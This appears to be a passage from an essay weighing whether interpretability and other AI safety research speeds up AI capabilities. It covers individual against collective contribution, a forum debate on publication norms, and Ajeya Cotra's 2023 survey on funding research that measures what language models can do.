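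Paul Christiano used the size argument in 2023 to defend research on human feedback. According to Mowshowitz, he now sees a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and wants to pause AI development until alignment and security are much better. These views may be consistent because someone can think that very little time is left and that safety researchers' side effects are only a tiny part of the reason.

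### One person and the whole group

The average member of a capabilities field of 100,000 accounts for 0.001% of its progress and brings AI about 2.6 minutes closer each year, the same as the ten interpretability researchers at *σ* = 0.1. If 2.6 minutes is too little to matter, then almost every engineer at a frontier lab can say the same of their own work, although together they produce nearly all the progress.

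Two commenters on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* disagreed about what to compare Gwern's influence on AI capabilities with. One had named him as someone who influenced capabilities without aiming to, because several deep-learning researchers had cited him as an influence. The other put Gwern's share below 0.1% and said an effect isn't "pretty substantial" if a thousand things can have one that large. The first replied that almost nobody reaches 0.1%. In a field of 100,000 people, someone with a 0.1% share would have 100 times the average effect, and at most 1,000 people could have separate shares that large.

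The first commenter viewed publication norms differently because they affect many people at once. The commenter estimated that norms like those Hobbhahn and Chan proposed could change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10%, and so change the chance of human extinction by 0.1–1%. One of the commenter's reasons was that university courses widely use Chris Olah's explanations of neural networks. The other commenter replied that courses pick material because it is interesting and well presented, and that such material doesn't necessarily make anyone a better engineer.

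By the end, the sceptic agreed that publication norms could have a substantial effect on capabilities, and defended only the claim that almost no individual has such an effect. The sceptic still objected that the proposed norms would also slow interpretability, and that this would increase the risk overall.

The norms would have to influence many people to have a 10% effect. With *λ* at 0.5, capabilities research becomes 10% slower if 19% of its researchers stop. Someone in a related debate similarly estimated that AI would arrive 5–10% later if a fifth of capabilities researchers left for alignment, allowing for diminishing returns and assuming that half of progress comes from computing power. For interpretability researchers alone to change the speed by 10%, *σ* would have to be about 21. A value that high is plausible for norms that much of the capabilities field adopts, but not for norms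 that only interpretability researchers follow.

The same debate shows why people disagree about individual restraint. One side held that every small decision not to speed up AI adds to the time humanity has. The other thought that a bright doctoral student who avoided capabilities research would delay AI by about zero and would learn much less about how AI works. Someone pointed out in reply that most people's expected effect on solving alignment is also about zero, so a student who counts the small benefit of their future safety work also has to count the small delay and compare the two.

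Nielsen came across a similar attitude to climate change in 2019, when he asked people on Twitter what they were doing about it and received about 150 replies. A surprising number of the people who replied were very worried but did nothing directly except vote. Some argued that their own emissions were only a symptom, and that they should work on the systemic causes. Nielsen doesn't fully agree, but thinks it is right to look for the causes.

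Small contributions add up, so it is fairer to ask what would happen if everyone in the same position stopped. If all capabilities researchers stopped, progress would nearly cease. If all 1,000 interpretability researchers stopped, each year of their absence would delay AI by 4.4 hours if *σ* = 0.1, or by 3.6 days if *σ* = 2. The field would also lose all its safety research. Under this test, the size argument doesn't excuse capabilities researchers as a group, but it still excuses interpretability researchers unless *σ* is much higher than the record suggests.

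The test depends on who belongs to the group. Soares is fairly confident that many of the people who justify capabilities work at the large labs by saying that they also help alignment do more harm than good. If such people make up a fifth of the capabilities field, their departure would slow it by about 10%, and the small size of interpretability research doesn't excuse them. Their departure might also do harm that these calculations leave out. The person who estimated a delay of 5–10% opposed such an exodus because the remaining researchers would be those least concerned about safety.

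### Asking other people before accelerating AI

In 2023, Ajeya Cotra's team at the funder Open Philanthropy planned to pay for research measuring what language models can do. She expected the measurements to bring superhuman AI closer, for example by revealing commercial uses and attracting investment. But she thought they would do more good than harm, because they would show people how fast AI was advancing and allow precautions that depend on a model's abilities.

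Cotra was worried about the unilateralist's curse. When many people could each take a risky action, the most optimistic of them may go ahead even if most of the others think it's harmful. So she asked 47 relatively senior people who worked full time on reducing existential risk from AI whether the funding would be good or bad overall.

| Overall view | Respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Positive | 11 |
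| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |
| No reply | 17 |

Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had opposed the plan, 25 of the 47 people invited would still have supported it. But Cotra chose whom to invite and gave her own opinion in the invitation, and support was less enthusiastic than the totals suggest. Only 16 of the 30 respondents had a positive first instinct, and 11 felt torn.

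In the survey, Cotra told respondents to expect the project to accelerate AI somewhat and asked them to judge the whole plan, not to estimate the size of the acceleration. The 25 people who answered favourably thought the benefits probably outweighed the acceleration, but they may not have thought the acceleration was negligible.

The few published comments suggest that the kind of work mattered. Jonathan Uesato was even more confident about tests for dangerous capabilities, partly because they contribute less directly to general progress. Oliver Habryka leaned positive but thought it would be bad to spend $5 million training leading language models on many different games. He thought smaller projects, under about $1 million, were probably good on balance. Soares had no idea whether the plan would help, and feared the measurements might give people a false sense of security.

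Habryka was less sure that generic interpretability research was cost-effective, or even good on balance, than he was about Cotra's plan, but he still guessed that it was.
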